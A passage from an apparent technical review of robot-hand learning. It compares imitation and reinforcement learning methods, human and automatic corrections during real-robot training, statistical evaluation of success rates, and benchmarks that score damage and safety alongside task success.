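PPO's result is even weaker evidence about its method. The imitation weight was scheduled to fall from 1 to 0.05 over 2.5 million steps, but training ended after one million, when the weight was still 0.62. At the normal pace of the curriculum, about three quarters of episodes would still have started from a demonstrated state at that point. PPO also ran on 64 copies of the task, far fewer than the thousands usual for robot hands.

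RLPD's drop from 54% to 18% in new scenes shows a risk of training from images. Its vision network was trained from scratch in a single scene, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Diffusion Policy dropped almost as sharply despite starting with a network already trained on ordinary photographs. π0.5 lost only three points.

None of the methods reliably completed a whole sequence of these tasks. ACT completed two of the ten sequences, in 8% and 4% of attempts. RLPD, PPO, Diffusion Policy and GR00T completed none, and the four verified results for π0.5 are also zero. RLPD opened a package in 92% of attempts and took out the apple in 42%, so multiplying the rates gives an expected 39% for doing both, but it never did both. The first policy probably leaves the hand or the package in a state that the second did not encounter in training.

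### Choosing a method and its weight

With around 100 good demonstrations of a short task, the first thing to train is an imitation policy, partly because it needs no practice and provides a baseline success rate for other methods. If the policy succeeds sometimes but not often enough, adding the reward is likely to help. If it never gets past a certain stage, more recordings of that stage or a better way to start from it will probably help more than further practice.

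When a good simulator is available and demonstrations are few or clumsy, the method with the best record is to start training episodes from demonstrated states, first near the goal and then progressively earlier. This works without recorded actions, although an imitation loss is worth adding if the style of movement matters. An engineer who can run thousands of copies of the simulation can combine the method with PPO. OmniReset uses a program to generate comparable starting states, and is worth trying first if the robot has a simple gripper.

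Robot time is scarce on real hardware, so methods that reuse every step, such as RLPD, make more sense there. The standard settings need to change first, because RLPD began with 5,000 random steps in DexArena, which would mean over four minutes of random movement on a real hand. Attempts by a cloned policy can fill the replay buffer instead. If the cloned policy already works fairly well, another option is a residual policy, which adds small corrections to it.

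The weight on the demonstrations is hard to set in advance, because the same number means different things in different tasks. If an engineer multiplies all rewards by ten, the critic's slope also grows about tenfold while the imitation loss stays the same, so the demonstrations lose most of their influence. It's better to compare the actual size of the two gradients during training and to watch for these signs:

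| Sign during training | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Success levels off near the cloned policy's rate | Too much weight | Fade the loss sooner, or filter it with the critic |
| The policy repeats the demonstrators' pauses and slips | Too much weight | Filter the loss, or remove the worst recordings |
| Success drops below the cloned policy's rate in the first updates | Too little weight, or an untrained critic | Raise the weight, and let the critic learn before the policy changes |
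| The policy finishes one stage and then waits | Too little weight on later stages | Keep the loss for longer, or start some episodes later in the task |
| The hand moves in fast or odd ways that nobody demonstrated | Too little weight | Raise the weight, and end episodes that break a speed or force limit |

When a policy's actions move further from the demonstrated ones during training, it is probably improving on the demonstrator if its success rate is also rising. If success is falling, the policy is losing what it copied.

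An imitation loss also keeps the hand close to movements that a person chose, but this protection fades as the weight of the loss decreases. To avoid this, Ping and colleagues limited their PPO policy's average command for each joint to the range in the demonstrations plus a 10% margin throughout training. Such a limit takes almost no extra work, but it applies to each joint separately, so the fingers can still collide or squeeze too hard even when every joint stays within its limit.

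## Training on the physical robot with human or automatic corrections

Limits on each joint don't stop a hand from dropping the ball or trapping it against the table. On a physical robot, a person or a program can take over just before that happens and carry out a better movement, which then becomes training data. Each step of the full procedure is meant to make success more likely and damage less likely:

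1. Start from a cloned policy. If it succeeds in 14% of attempts, the first reward comes after about seven attempts on average, and the robot spends those attempts on movements that resemble a person's.
2. Freeze that policy and learn only a small correction to its actions. The robot then explores movements that almost work, and its commands stay close to the cloned ones.
3. Let the robot act by itself. It reaches the states where its own policy goes wrong, which demonstrations seldom contain, while force limits and an emergency stop remain active.
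4. Take over before a failure. This protects the object and the hand, and the attempt continues into later stages that the policy can't yet reach alone.
5. Store the correction. The training data now contain a way out of a bad situation, so the policy should need fewer rescues from it.
6. Withdraw the help as the policy improves. The policy can then find better movements than the operator's, and the engineer learns how it behaves when nobody steps in.

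Few systems include all six steps, and much of the evidence comes from robots with simple grippers.

### Small corrections to a frozen policy

A residual policy adds its output to the action of a base policy that no longer changes:

$$a_t = a^{\text{base}}_t + \pi_\theta(s_t, a^{\text{base}}_t)$$

Training adjusts $\theta$ to raise the critic's estimate for the whole sum, $Q(s_t, a_t)$, and the engineer keeps the second term small with a cap or a penalty. Suppose the base policy places 20 of a hand's 24 joints accurately enough that a small disturbance won't spoil the grasp. If each of the other four joints needs a correction from one particular half of the permitted range, a random correction succeeds one time in 16.

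Ankile, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Off-Policy RL for Finetuning Behavior Cloning Policies*, used their method, ResFiT, to train a residual policy on a wheeled humanoid robot with two five-fingered hands and 29 degrees of freedom. The base policy, ACT, here predicts a chunk of 30 commands for each of the 29 joints, or 870 numbers. Searching among that many numbers would be impractical, so the residual policy chooses only 29 corrections, one per joint, at every step. This lets the robot react to a slip in the middle of a chunk.

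ResFiT draws half of each training batch from demonstrations and half from the robot's practice, as RLPD does. Before training starts, the robot fills the buffer by running the cloned policy with a little noise added.

In one of the two real tasks, which is similar to the ball task, the right hand picks up a small woolly ball from a random place on a table and puts it into a container. The cloned policy, trained on about 1,000 demonstrations with four objects, succeeded with this ball only 14% of the time. It usually failed because the hand hovered over the ball or missed the grasp. During practice on both tasks, the only reward was a 1 for success. The success rate with the ball rose to 64% after 134 attempts. On the second task, passing a soft package from one hand to the other, the success rate rose from 23% to 64% after 343 attempts.

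Practice on the ball took about 15 minutes of robot movement, not counting the resets or the recording of the demonstrations. A person marked each attempt as a success or failure and put the ball back afterward. To compare the policies fairly, the team ran both from the same starting positions without telling the evaluator which was which.

In simulation, ResFiT learned to put a lid on a box in about 200,000 steps, while a residual trained with PPO needed 40 million. At 20 steps per second, ResFiT's training would take about three hours on a robot and PPO's would take 23 days. The team also tried cloning the robot's own successful attempts, but this barely improved the policy. They suspect that most failures came from a lack of precision, which is hard to gain by copying.

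Ankile and colleagues describe the frozen cloned policy as an implicit safety constraint. Policies they trained without it moved faster and more aggressively, in ways unsuitable for a real robot. The constraint also keeps the residual policy from finding a fundamentally different strategy. If the cloned policy always grasps from above, and a ball against a wall needs a grasp from the side, the residual policy probably won't discover the side grasp.

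### Moving the fingers together

Even small corrections can break a grasp if they move every joint independently. When one finger lifts slightly and its neighbour presses harder, the ball can roll out of the hand. WHIRL, the system that Yin and colleagues built around a 16-joint hand with a human operator, therefore restricts the residual for the fingers to three patterns of joints moving together:

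$$\Delta a^{\text{hand}} = W^\top z$$

where $z$ contains three numbers, and each row of the 3 × 16 matrix $W$ lists how far every joint moves in one pattern. The algorithm explores by varying $z$.

If the three patterns are at right angles to each other in the 16-dimensional space of joint commands, and independent noise is equally strong in every direction, only 3/16 (19%) of the noise's squared size lies along the patterns. The other 81% moves the fingers out of coordination. Noise in $z$ moves the fingers only along the patterns. It might close all the fingers a little further, which changes the grip without pulling them apart.

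Noise in $z$ can still make the hand drop the ball if it opens all the fingers at once, and three patterns may not be enough to correct one misplaced finger. Yin and colleagues don't compare their patterns with independent noise on the same hand, so the support for this step comes from the earlier experiments with human-derived patterns and from LAMP, where noise on individual finger joints ruined most of the tasks.

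### Corrections from an operator

Much of the recent work on corrections builds on HIL-SERL, which Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) presented in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*. HIL-SERL extends an earlier system called SERL. Both train a policy on a real robot from demonstrations and practice, but HIL-SERL also lets an operator take over during training. It uses no cloned policy or residual, so the demonstrations help only through the replay buffer.

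The operator first drives the robot to collect about 200 examples of a finished task and 1,000 of an unfinished one. A classifier trained on these examples supplies the reward, 1 for a finished task and 0 otherwise. Next, the operator records 20 to 30 demonstrations.

During training, the operator watches with one hand on a 3D mouse. When the policy gets stuck or heads for a state it can't recover from, the operator moves the mouse, and the robot carries out the operator's action instead of the policy's. Takeovers are frequent and long at first, then short later in training. The policy improved fastest when the operator made specific corrections and otherwise left the robot to explore.

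HIL-SERL stores steps in a demonstration buffer and a practice buffer. The operator's corrections go into both, while the policy's own steps go only into the practice buffer. Each training batch draws half its steps from each buffer, so training uses each correction step more often than each of the policy's own steps. If the demonstrations contain 2,500 steps and the operator controlled 1,000 of the robot's 10,000 practice steps, the demonstration buffer holds 3,500 steps, and training draws each correction step about four times as often as each of the policy's own.

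HIL-SERL learned 12 skills, including inserting a memory card, fitting a timing belt and whipping a block out of a Jenga tower, and succeeded in 100 out of 100 attempts at each. Training took 1 to 2.5 hours per skill, except for the timing belt, which took six. Imitation policies succeeded 49.7% of the time on average, although most of them had learned from as many attempts and corrections as HIL-SERL. They also took 9.6 seconds per attempt, compared with 5.4 for HIL-SERL.

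The team compared several ways of using human data on three of the tasks. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Training | Memory card | Car dashboard | Flipping an object in a pan |
|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations or corrections | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cloning 200 demonstrations | 12 | 35 | 46 |
| Residual on a cloned policy | 0 | 0 | 97 |
| 200 demonstrations in the buffer, no corrections | 48 | 0 | 100 |
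| HIL-SERL | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Corrections made the difference on the first two tasks. For flipping, where taking over is impractical, demonstrations and practice were enough.

The residual method's failure on the memory card and dashboard tasks seems to contradict ResFiT's success from a base policy that was about as weak. Luo and colleagues blame the poor cloned policies, but they used a residual method from 2019, and ResFiT adds layer normalisation, updates over several steps and demonstrations in every batch. When Ankile and colleagues removed such features one at a time in simulation, learning usually slowed or collapsed on the harder tasks. The training method probably matters as much as the base policy's success rate.

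All of HIL-SERL's robots used grippers, which only open, close or stay as they are. The same is true of some much newer work. *ReF-HIL* (2026), for example, changes how the critic learns from human actions and tests this on five tasks with a two-fingered gripper.

### Corrections from a single recording

Having an operator watch every attempt is expensive. In *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) replace the operator with a few geometric rules. Their system, AutoSERL, needs one demonstration of a task in which the robot already holds an object and has to insert it, hang it up or hook it onto something.

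The engineer replays the demonstration and marks two recovery points on it. The first is a safe position the robot can retreat to. The second is where the held object is in firm contact with its target, such as a plug that has entered its socket.

A sliding window covers a stretch of the demonstrated path as long as the part between the recovery points, and moves forward by one recorded position at every step. If the robot is more than 2 cm from the nearest position in the window, and that position is ahead of the robot, a motion planner drives the robot to within 5 mm of it. If the policy moves the robot too slowly, the window soon gets ahead and the planner pulls the robot forward. The planner also brings the robot back when a faulty critic steers it away from the target. The demonstration avoided obstacles, so staying near it reduces the risk of a collision.

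The program treats the robot as stuck if it is between the recovery points and has advanced less than 5 mm along the path in 20 steps. It then moves the robot to the first recovery point and replays the demonstration up to the second.

Once an episode succeeds with fewer than ten interventions, the program switches off both kinds of help for the rest of training.

AutoSERL stores the corrected steps in both buffers, as HIL-SERL does. A person still marks each attempt as a success or failure. The table compares AutoSERL with behavior cloning and with SERL and HIL-SERL, which each started with 20 demonstrations. All tests ran without help.

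| Task | AutoSERL: minutes to reach 50/50 | SERL: successes after the same time | HIL-SERL: minutes to reach 50/50 | Cloning: successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USB insertion | 8 | 20/50 | 6 | 5/50 |
| Plug insertion | 8 | 0/50 | 8 | 2/50 |
| Coat hanger | 33 | 0/50 | 48 | 37/50 |
| Correction tape | 25 | 6/50 | 60 | 38/50 |
| Spoon | 35 | 0/50 | 70 | 0/50 |
| Drawer | 45 | 0/50 | 45 | 35/50 |

AutoSERL was at least as fast as a human operator on five of the six tasks. It also did more than copy the recorded demonstration, since its trained policy for the plug took 54 steps, compared with 99 in the demonstration.

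Each rule improved the results. Without the sliding window, the robot took longer to learn the two insertion tasks. With the window but no recovery rule, it did worse than under SERL, because the window could pull it into positions where it jammed. On the drawer task, when the help never ended, performance peaked after about 19,500 steps and then declined as the policy came to rely on the corrections. Ending the help at the first success with fewer than 50 interventions also worked less well than waiting for one with fewer than ten, because the policy lost guidance too early.

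In the main tests, the object and the target always started in the same place, so a robot could perhaps pass fairly often by replaying the demonstration. The study doesn't include that comparison. When the team varied the plug's starting position by up to 3 cm, AutoSERL still learned better than SERL, but they left the help on throughout training.

AutoSERL also doesn't solve exploration with fingers. Each action has six numbers, three for shifting the gripper or hand and three for rotating it. Four of the tasks used a five-fingered hand, but the policy didn't control its fingers. For the plug, the policy could rotate the gripper or hand only about half a degree in each direction, so it mostly searched for a position. In the ball task, similar rules could bring the palm to the ball, but returning the palm to a recovery point wouldn't pick up a ball that the fingers had dropped. Liu and colleagues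 leave larger action spaces to future work.

### Predicting when a person would step in

Unlike AutoSERL, WHIRL controls the fingers. Its robot is a LEAP Hand mounted on an arm. The operator steers the arm with a 3D mouse and the fingers with a glove, and takes over by pressing a foot pedal.

When the operator presses the pedal, the glove rarely has the same posture as the robot's hand. If the robot copied the glove immediately, its fingers would jump and might drop the object. WHIRL therefore adds only the change in the glove's posture since the takeover at time $t_0$:

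$$q_t = q^{\text{robot}}_{t_0} + R(g_t) - R(g_{t_0})$$

where $g_t$ is the glove's posture and $R$ translates it into joint angles for the robot. At $t_0$ the two glove terms cancel, so the hand starts from exactly where it was.

Each task begins with 15 to 30 demonstrations, a cloned policy and a residual limited to the three finger patterns. The new element is a model that predicts what follows each action. It estimates the next state, the chance of reward $\hat r$, the chance that the episode ends $\hat d$, and the chance $\hat p$ that the operator will have control at the next step. Besides following the critic, the policy learns to prefer actions with a high value of

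$$\hat r - \hat d - 0.4\,\hat p - u$$

where $u$ measures how much five copies of the model disagree about the next state. If two actions differ only in the predicted chance of a takeover, 50% for one and 10% for the other, the first scores 0.16 lower. An operator usually steps in before the object falls, so this penalty warns the policy earlier than a penalty for dropping the object would.

The table counts successes achieved without any help. In it, ResFiT is a residual trained without takeovers, and the next column adds takeovers but not the model.

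| Task | Cloning | ResFiT | Residual with takeovers | WHIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a cube | 20/30 | 25/30 | 25/30 | 30/30 |
| Pick up a LEGO piece | 19/30 | 24/30 | 23/30 | 29/30 |
| Pick up and place | 13/30 | 19/30 | 18/30 | 27/30 |
| Pull a drawer | 11/20 | 14/20 | 15/20 | 19/20 |
| Open drawer, place object, close drawer | 7/20 | 13/20 | 12/20 | 17/20 |

Takeovers without the model made almost no difference to final success, although they may have prevented drops during training. Most of the benefit over ResFiT came from the model.

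The model also reduced the operator's work. At the end of training on the drawer task, the operator controlled 11.3% of the robot's steps without the model and 1.8% with it, or about 2.5 and 0.4 seconds of a 22.5-second attempt. On the three picking tasks, both methods eventually needed no takeovers, but WHIRL reached that point sooner. When the team kept the model but removed the takeover term from the policy's training, the operator's share of steps fell more slowly on both tasks they tested, so the takeover prediction itself contributes to the reduction.

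Training was short, at about 8,000 steps, or seven minutes of movement, for each of the first four tasks. The objects stayed the same, and their positions varied only within the area that the demonstrations covered. The bigger weakness is that every result comes from one training run with one operator, who knew which method was running. A fixed rule limits the resulting bias. The operator took over only when the hand was about to leave its workspace, or when it had dropped the object or visibly lost its grip but could still pick the object up, and returned control as soon as the danger had passed. But the operator still had to judge when the rule applied, and a second run could give different results.

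### Collecting corrections first, training afterwards

The systems described so far update the policy while the robot practises. For a very large policy, it is easier to collect a batch of attempts, train on the whole batch and repeat. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called RECAP. Its policy is a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into actions. The company Physical Intelligence had already trained this network on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots.

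Like Diffusion Policy, it refines random numbers into actions, which makes the probability of an action hard to calculate. Policy gradients need that probability, so RECAP takes another route:

1. Run the policy, mark each attempt as a success or failure, and let an operator correct some of the mistakes.
2. Train a second network on all the data to estimate how many steps remain until success.
3. Label each action as good or bad according to its advantage, and train the policy on everything with this label as an extra input.
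4. When the robot works, set the label to "good".

If the second network predicts 60 more steps at one moment and 45 more ten steps later, the robot has saved five steps, so its advantage is +5. If the later prediction is 70 instead, the robot has lost 20 steps, and the advantage is −20. A failed attempt can therefore supply good examples from before the mistake, and the policy can learn from the bad ones without imitating them.

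On some of the hardest tasks, RECAP more than doubled the number of tasks finished in a given time and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso for 13 hours, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. These long runs are much stronger evidence of reliability than 50 test attempts. However, few engineers have a policy with that much prior training.

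In *DexPIE*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2026) adapt the idea to a smaller policy for a five-fingered hand with six motors. Before taking over, the operator matches the robot's wrist and finger posture so that the two hands correspond, and software smooths the change. This takes longer than pressing WHIRL's pedal.

They also replace the good-or-bad label with a number between 0 and 1,

$$I = \text{sigmoid}\left(\alpha\,\frac{A - q_{\text{low}}}{q_{\text{high}} - q_{\text{low}}}\right)$$

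where $A$ is the advantage, $q_{\text{low}}$ and $q_{\text{high}}$ mark a low and a high value of it in the data, and $\alpha$ sets how sharply the label changes. RECAP gives the same label to an action that saves one step and an action that saves 15, if both are above its threshold. DexPIE gives the second a higher number.

DexPIE started with 30 to 43 demonstrations for each of three tasks: placing a bottle, putting tissues in a drawer, and opening a lid to put candy in a box. It then added 157 attempts, 59 of which included takeovers, collected in 55.4 minutes of robot time. One round of training on this data raised the average success rate by 37.3 percentage points over cloning. On all three tasks, DexPIE also outperformed both RECAP's two-valued labels and copying only the successful attempts.

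When the robot failed, the operator restored the scene to that stage, let the robot try again and stepped in before it repeated the mistake. The data then contained a failed and a corrected version of the same situation. Adding attempts from later stages raised success on the candy task from 74% to 82%, which is only four more successes in 50 trials.

The robot also has to move the same way during data collection as it will during use. When it paused during data collection to compute each new chunk of actions, the final policy succeeded 68% of the time on the drawer task, compared with 84% when it computed the next chunk while moving. The critic trained on the smoother attempts also evaluated new attempts more accurately.

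### What corrections cost

In two recent comparisons, operators running HIL-SERL controlled around half of the robot's steps. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) reports an average of 47.1% over five tasks, and *E2HiL* (Deng, Lin et al., 2026) reports 59.4% over six. HIL-SERL succeeded only 58% and 67% of the time in these tests, compared with the 100% its developers reported. The tasks, robots and operators were different, so the method alone doesn't guarantee perfect results.

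Steering a robot for half an hour or more per task is tiring, and a tired operator reacts later. A late takeover can harm learning as well as the hardware. Suppose the policy makes a bad movement at step 95, the operator takes over at step 100, and the task succeeds at step 130. With a discount of 0.98, the ordinary critic update gives the bad movement credit of $0.98^{35}$, or about 0.49, even though the operator's correction led to the success. The policy then becomes more likely to repeat the bad movement. Luo and colleagues warn of a related problem, in which long takeovers that end in success make the critic's estimates too high.

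PACT, the method in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, corrects this credit. It learns from the demonstrations to estimate progress and looks for a stretch before each takeover where progress drops. It then checks whether the critic rates the policy's action above the operator's at takeover. If the ratings are 0.6 and 0.5, PACT lowers the critic's targets by 0.1 at the end of that stretch and by about 0.005 at its start, where the evidence against the policy's actions is weaker. PACT also trains the policy directly towards the operator's action and away from its own.

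Average success rose from 58.0% to 82.5%, and the share of steps controlled by the operator fell from 47.1% to 32.3%. Training was also shorter, so the operator was in control for roughly 24 minutes per task instead of 40. The progress estimate can be wrong when a task involves repeated movements or legitimate backward steps, such as letting go of a ball to grasp it better.

WHIRL's model also learns the operator's habits. A cautious operator who takes over whenever the fingers come close to the table will teach it that low positions are risky, even if the ball can't be reached any other way. Yin and colleagues reduce this effect by using the predicted takeovers as a separate term in the policy's training and keeping them out of the reward and the critic, because a penalty in the reward would change which policy counts as best. The separate term still influences what the robot does, but an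 engineer can lower its weight without retraining the critic. Yin and colleagues accept that a much more or less cautious operator may require recalibration.

Corrections limit what the robot tries, and this drawback is the hardest to notice. If someone always catches the ball as soon as it starts to slip, the policy gets no practice in tightening its grip, and the critic's training data contains few examples of what happens when the grip isn't tightened. Corrections can also end exploration too early by making the policy strongly favor one movement. Deng and colleagues measured how strongly each stored step affected the spread of the policy's actions. In one task, the operator's steps had about 50 times as much influence on average as the robot's own.

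E2HiL filters out the steps with the most and the least influence when it updates the policy. Most of the steps it removes come from the operator. On six tasks, this raised HIL-SERL's success rate from 66.7% to 84.2% and cut the operator's share of the steps from 59.4% to 50.0%. In another test, the robot had to touch a cube that appeared in one of two places. With the filter, it kept exploring after it had learned the first position, found the second after about 20,000 steps and had learned it by 33,000. Without the filter, the robot learned more slowly and needed more help from the operator.

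Filtering can't supply experience that the robot never had, so the operator sometimes has to hold back from intervening. If a failure only means that someone has to pick up a soft ball, it makes sense to let some attempts fail and correct a second attempt from the same stage, as in DexPIE. But when the next movement could break a tendon or hurt someone, the operator should step in immediately and accept that the policy will learn less about that state. The policy may then still depend on being rescued there, which can't be seen from a success rate that includes rescued attempts.

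## Testing whether the trained robot succeeds and is safe

To test what a policy can do by itself, testers must turn off any help that kept it from failing during training, then count its successes and failures. A high success count doesn't prove that the policy is reliable or safe. Fifty successes in a row are still consistent with a failure rate of almost 6%, and a robot hand can deliver a ball every time but crush it in the process.

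### Running the policy without its helpers

For the ball task, a fair test could go like this:

1. Freeze the policy. Turn off learning and exploration noise, and keep a copy of the exact version under test.
2. Disable human takeovers, motion planners and recovery rules. Keep the emergency stop, and the force and speed limits that the robot will have in normal use.
3. Write down what counts as success before the first attempt. One possible rule is that the hand must hold the ball within 5 cm of the target for ten consecutive steps, and get there within 15 seconds.
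4. Draw new starting positions for the ball and the target at random, from the whole range that the robot will have to handle.
5. Try each position once. Count every timeout, drop, limit violation and emergency stop as a failure, even if the robot might have recovered.
6. Report the raw counts and the cause of every failure.

The WHIRL tests came close to this. Yin and colleagues disabled the takeover pedal, kept the operator only for emergency stops, and counted timeouts, drops and workspace violations as failures. But they used only starting positions within the demonstrated area, and Liu and colleagues didn't vary the starting positions at all in the main AutoSERL tests.

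Success criteria should be written down because people can disagree about whether a trial succeeded. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) describe three researchers watching a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate over the table, and tip the cup over while putting it down. Two called the trial a failure and the third called it a success. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend that the person who designs the behaviour write the criteria and someone else do the scoring. Whoever recorded the demonstrations shouldn't set up the test either, because they know which starting positions suit the robot. To compare two policies, the tester should alternate between them in one session, and the scorer shouldn't know which is running.

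The same team found that a good result may not last. A shirt-folding policy succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts from four starting positions. After the researchers reorganised the lab, it failed all eight attempts from the same positions. They noticed the drop only because they had recorded the positions and could reproduce them.

### What the counts can support

The earlier formula for an untrained policy with no successes also applies to a trained policy with no failures. After $n$ independent attempts without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, or somewhat less when $n$ is small.

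| Attempts, all successful | Failure rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

These are one-sided 95% bounds. For 50 successes in 50 attempts, the two-sided bound is 7.1% instead of 5.8%, so anyone reporting a bound has to state which kind it is. A single failure in 50 attempts raises the one-sided bound to 9.1%.

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, notes that attempts may be correlated because they share a setup or an operator, and that such bounds do not cover changed conditions. The bounds also apply to only one trained policy, and a second training run could produce a worse one. Liu and colleagues checked this for one task by training the plug policy with five random seeds, and all five reached 100% success or close to it.

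Comparisons between policies are harder. WHIRL picked up a cube in 30 of 30 attempts, and the same system without its predictive model did so in 25 of 30. Suppose that the two are equally good and that the five failures fell among the 60 attempts at random. The chance that all five land on the second policy is

$$\binom{30}{5} \Big/ \binom{60}{5} \approx 0.026$$

This is the one-sided result of Fisher's exact test. The two-sided version also counts the equally lopsided result in the other direction, which doubles the value to 0.052. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the difference is significant only in the one-sided version, so the reader has to know which was used. Yin and colleagues state that their test is one-sided and that they didn't correct for testing five tasks. The simplest correction divides the threshold by five, to 0.01. Only the pick-and-place result meets that threshold, at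 0.008, and its two-sided value of 0.015 doesn't. WHIRL did better on all five tasks, which is stronger evidence than the result on any one of them.

Most studies of robot hands are too small for such comparisons. Abuelsamen found that the most common sample is ten attempts per task or condition, and that 19 of 89 papers with real-robot experiments do not report the number of attempts. Measuring a single success rate to within ten percentage points takes about 100 attempts. According to *Physical AI*, distinguishing a policy that succeeds 60% of the time from one that succeeds 70% of the time takes about 356 attempts with each.

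Starting both policies from the same positions reduces the number of attempts needed, because a difficult position then counts against both. Abuelsamen calculates that 57 such pairs can establish a 20-point difference if one policy succeeds and the other fails in about 30% of them. Scoring partial progress can reduce the number even further. He cites a case in which 18 graded attempts were enough to detect a difference that needed 80 pass-or-fail attempts.

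How a policy fails can matter more than how often it fails. Kress-Gazit and colleagues compared two policies that put an energy bar on a tray, which succeeded 13 and 14 times in 20 attempts each. When the first policy failed, it had usually missed the bar or dropped it. The second picked up the bar every time but sometimes put it in the wrong place. If the object were a glass, the second policy would be a much better choice.

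### Why success needs a separate safety score

*SoftVTBench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well a simulated gripper puts soft objects such as pastries into a container. The gripper can drop a pastry by holding it too loosely, but it can also squash one and still deliver it. The benchmark therefore gives two scores, one for reaching the goal and one that also requires no drop and no squeezing beyond a limit set for each object. Adding touch sensors raised the second score from 21.4% to 35.6% on one set of tasks while the first stayed about the same, so measuring only success would have missed the improvement.

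A robot can also score well on safety because it does very little. *MANIGUARD* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested large pretrained policies on 200 simulated household tasks with rules such as not toppling nearby objects. Without further training, the policies followed the rules in 78 to 83% of attempts but completed fewer than 2% of the tasks. They often touched nothing relevant, and when they did, they broke a rule in 30 to 54% of attempts.

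The overall violation rate is a product:

$$P(\text{violation}) = P(\text{robot touches something}) \times P(\text{violation} \mid \text{touch})$$

The second factor fell for all three policies that the team tested before and after training on safe demonstrations. SmolVLA's overall violation rate still rose from 16.8% to 37.3%, because the robot attempted far more. Between 6% and 21% of the trained policies' successes broke a rule. Two policies with almost identical success rates, 32.0% and 31.8%, had violation rates of 23.8% and 17.5%.

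*RATE* (2026) reports the share of successful attempts that stayed within a contact limit. A policy that succeeds in only two of 50 attempts would score 100% if it stayed within the limit both times. The share of all attempts that succeeded without exceeding the limit is a more useful main figure to report.

Force is often the most practical thing to measure on a real robot. *A Hierarchical Approach to Imitation Learning for Manipulation Tasks* (2026), in which a robot separates sheets with a chisel, records the peak force in each attempt. An attempt counts as a success only if it finishes the cut and passes a quality score that accounts for force spikes and visible damage.

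### OopsieVerse: measuring damage in simulation

Ordinary simulators compute contact forces but not the damage those forces cause. *OOPSIEVERSE* (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, 2026) adds a damage model to two such simulators. Every part of every object, including the robot, starts with a health of 100. Damage lowers it permanently, and an object's overall health equals that of its least healthy part.

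For mechanical damage, the model splits the contact forces on a part into those along its acceleration, $F_\parallel$, which are typical of impacts, and those across it, $F_\perp$, which are typical of squeezing. The damage in one step is

$$d = \Lambda \max(\alpha F_\parallel + \beta F_\perp - E,\ 0)$$

where $E$ is the load that the part can bear, $\Lambda$ is how quickly it breaks beyond that, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are its sensitivities to impact and squeezing. The wineglass has $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.5$, $E = 15$ and $\Lambda = 100$. Squeezing forces that add up to 30 newtons do nothing to it, and 32 newtons destroy it in a single step. Heat damage grows with the number of degrees outside a safe range, and liquid damage with the number of droplets touching the part. Only one of the two simulators supports heat and liquids.

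Users choose these numbers, and the defaults don't suit every purpose. The robot has $\alpha = 0.01$ and $E = 70$, so a pure impact does it no damage below 7,000 newtons. Anyone studying fingers that hit a table would have to lower that threshold. The formula also doesn't account for the length of a time step, so doubling the number of steps per second would roughly double the damage from a long squeeze unless the user adjusts $\Lambda$.

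Balaji and colleagues tested GR00T on eight of the benchmark's 32 tasks without task-specific training. The first two columns of figures are percentages of attempts, and the last is the average health of the scene.

| Task | Completed | Completed without damage | Average health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attach a camera to a tripod | 8 | 4 | 71 |
| Open a microwave door | 92 | 4 | 34 |
| Pick up a scrubbing brush | 28 | 8 | 85 |
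| Ignite wood | 60 | 0 | 8 |
| Open a single door | 92 | 32 | 51 |
| Turn on a microwave | 92 | 12 | 41 |
| Move an object from counter to microwave | 20 | 20 | 29 |
| Turn on a stove | 88 | 8 | 0.2 |

The pretrained policy GR00T completed 60% of attempts on average, but only 11% without damage. In the counter-to-microwave task, every success was harmless, but average health across all attempts was only 29, so the failed attempts must have done the damage. A safety score that covers only successes would have missed this damage. Another pretrained policy, π0, completed 17.5% of attempts on the last four tasks, none of them safely.

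Balaji and colleagues report 30 attempts per task, but all the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests 25 attempts. The stove's health may be given as a fraction, which would make it 22 on the scale used in the other rows. The gap between success and safety depends on the chosen thresholds, which nobody calibrated by breaking real objects.

The team also trained its own policies by imitation. People recorded half the demonstrations with each object's health shown on screen. A policy trained on all the recordings wiped a countertop every time, but kept every object's health above 95 only 35% of the time. Training only on recordings made with the health display, or removing the harmful parts of the data, substantially raised the rate of safe completion across five tasks.

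In the reinforcement learning experiments, damage was subtracted from the reward. Without this penalty, a policy learned to put down a plate by dropping it, since that was the quickest way to get it closer to the goal. With the penalty, over 80% of attempts were successful and safe, compared with almost none without it. Safe completion rose from 20% to 100% for moving a cup of water and from 13% to 33% for shelving a cereal box.

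Finally, they tested two imitation policies on a real arm with a gripper, giving each policy 20 attempts across two tasks. The policy trained without damage information completed 14 attempts and behaved unsafely in 15, for example by spilling water on a laptop. The policy trained on filtered recordings completed 15 and behaved unsafely in 3. Judged by success rates alone, the two policies would have looked equivalent. The difference in unsafe behaviour is unlikely to have arisen by chance (Fisher's test, two-sided p ≈ 0.0003), although people judged the damage by eye.

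### What to record during training

A final test is too short to say much about wear. Fifty attempts of 15 seconds amount to 12.5 minutes of movement. If nothing breaks in that time, the data are still compatible with a breakage every four minutes, by the same rule of three. Twenty hours of training without a breakage would put the limit at one every 6.7 hours. The policy changes during training, so this isn't a direct measurement of the final version, but it's much better than 12 minutes. The log should include:

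- the peak contact force and motor current in every attempt, since an average hides a single hard blow
- every limit violation, and every near miss, such as a force above 80% of the limit
- every repair, with the part and its hours of use
- every reset by hand, with the reason for it
- the share of steps under human control

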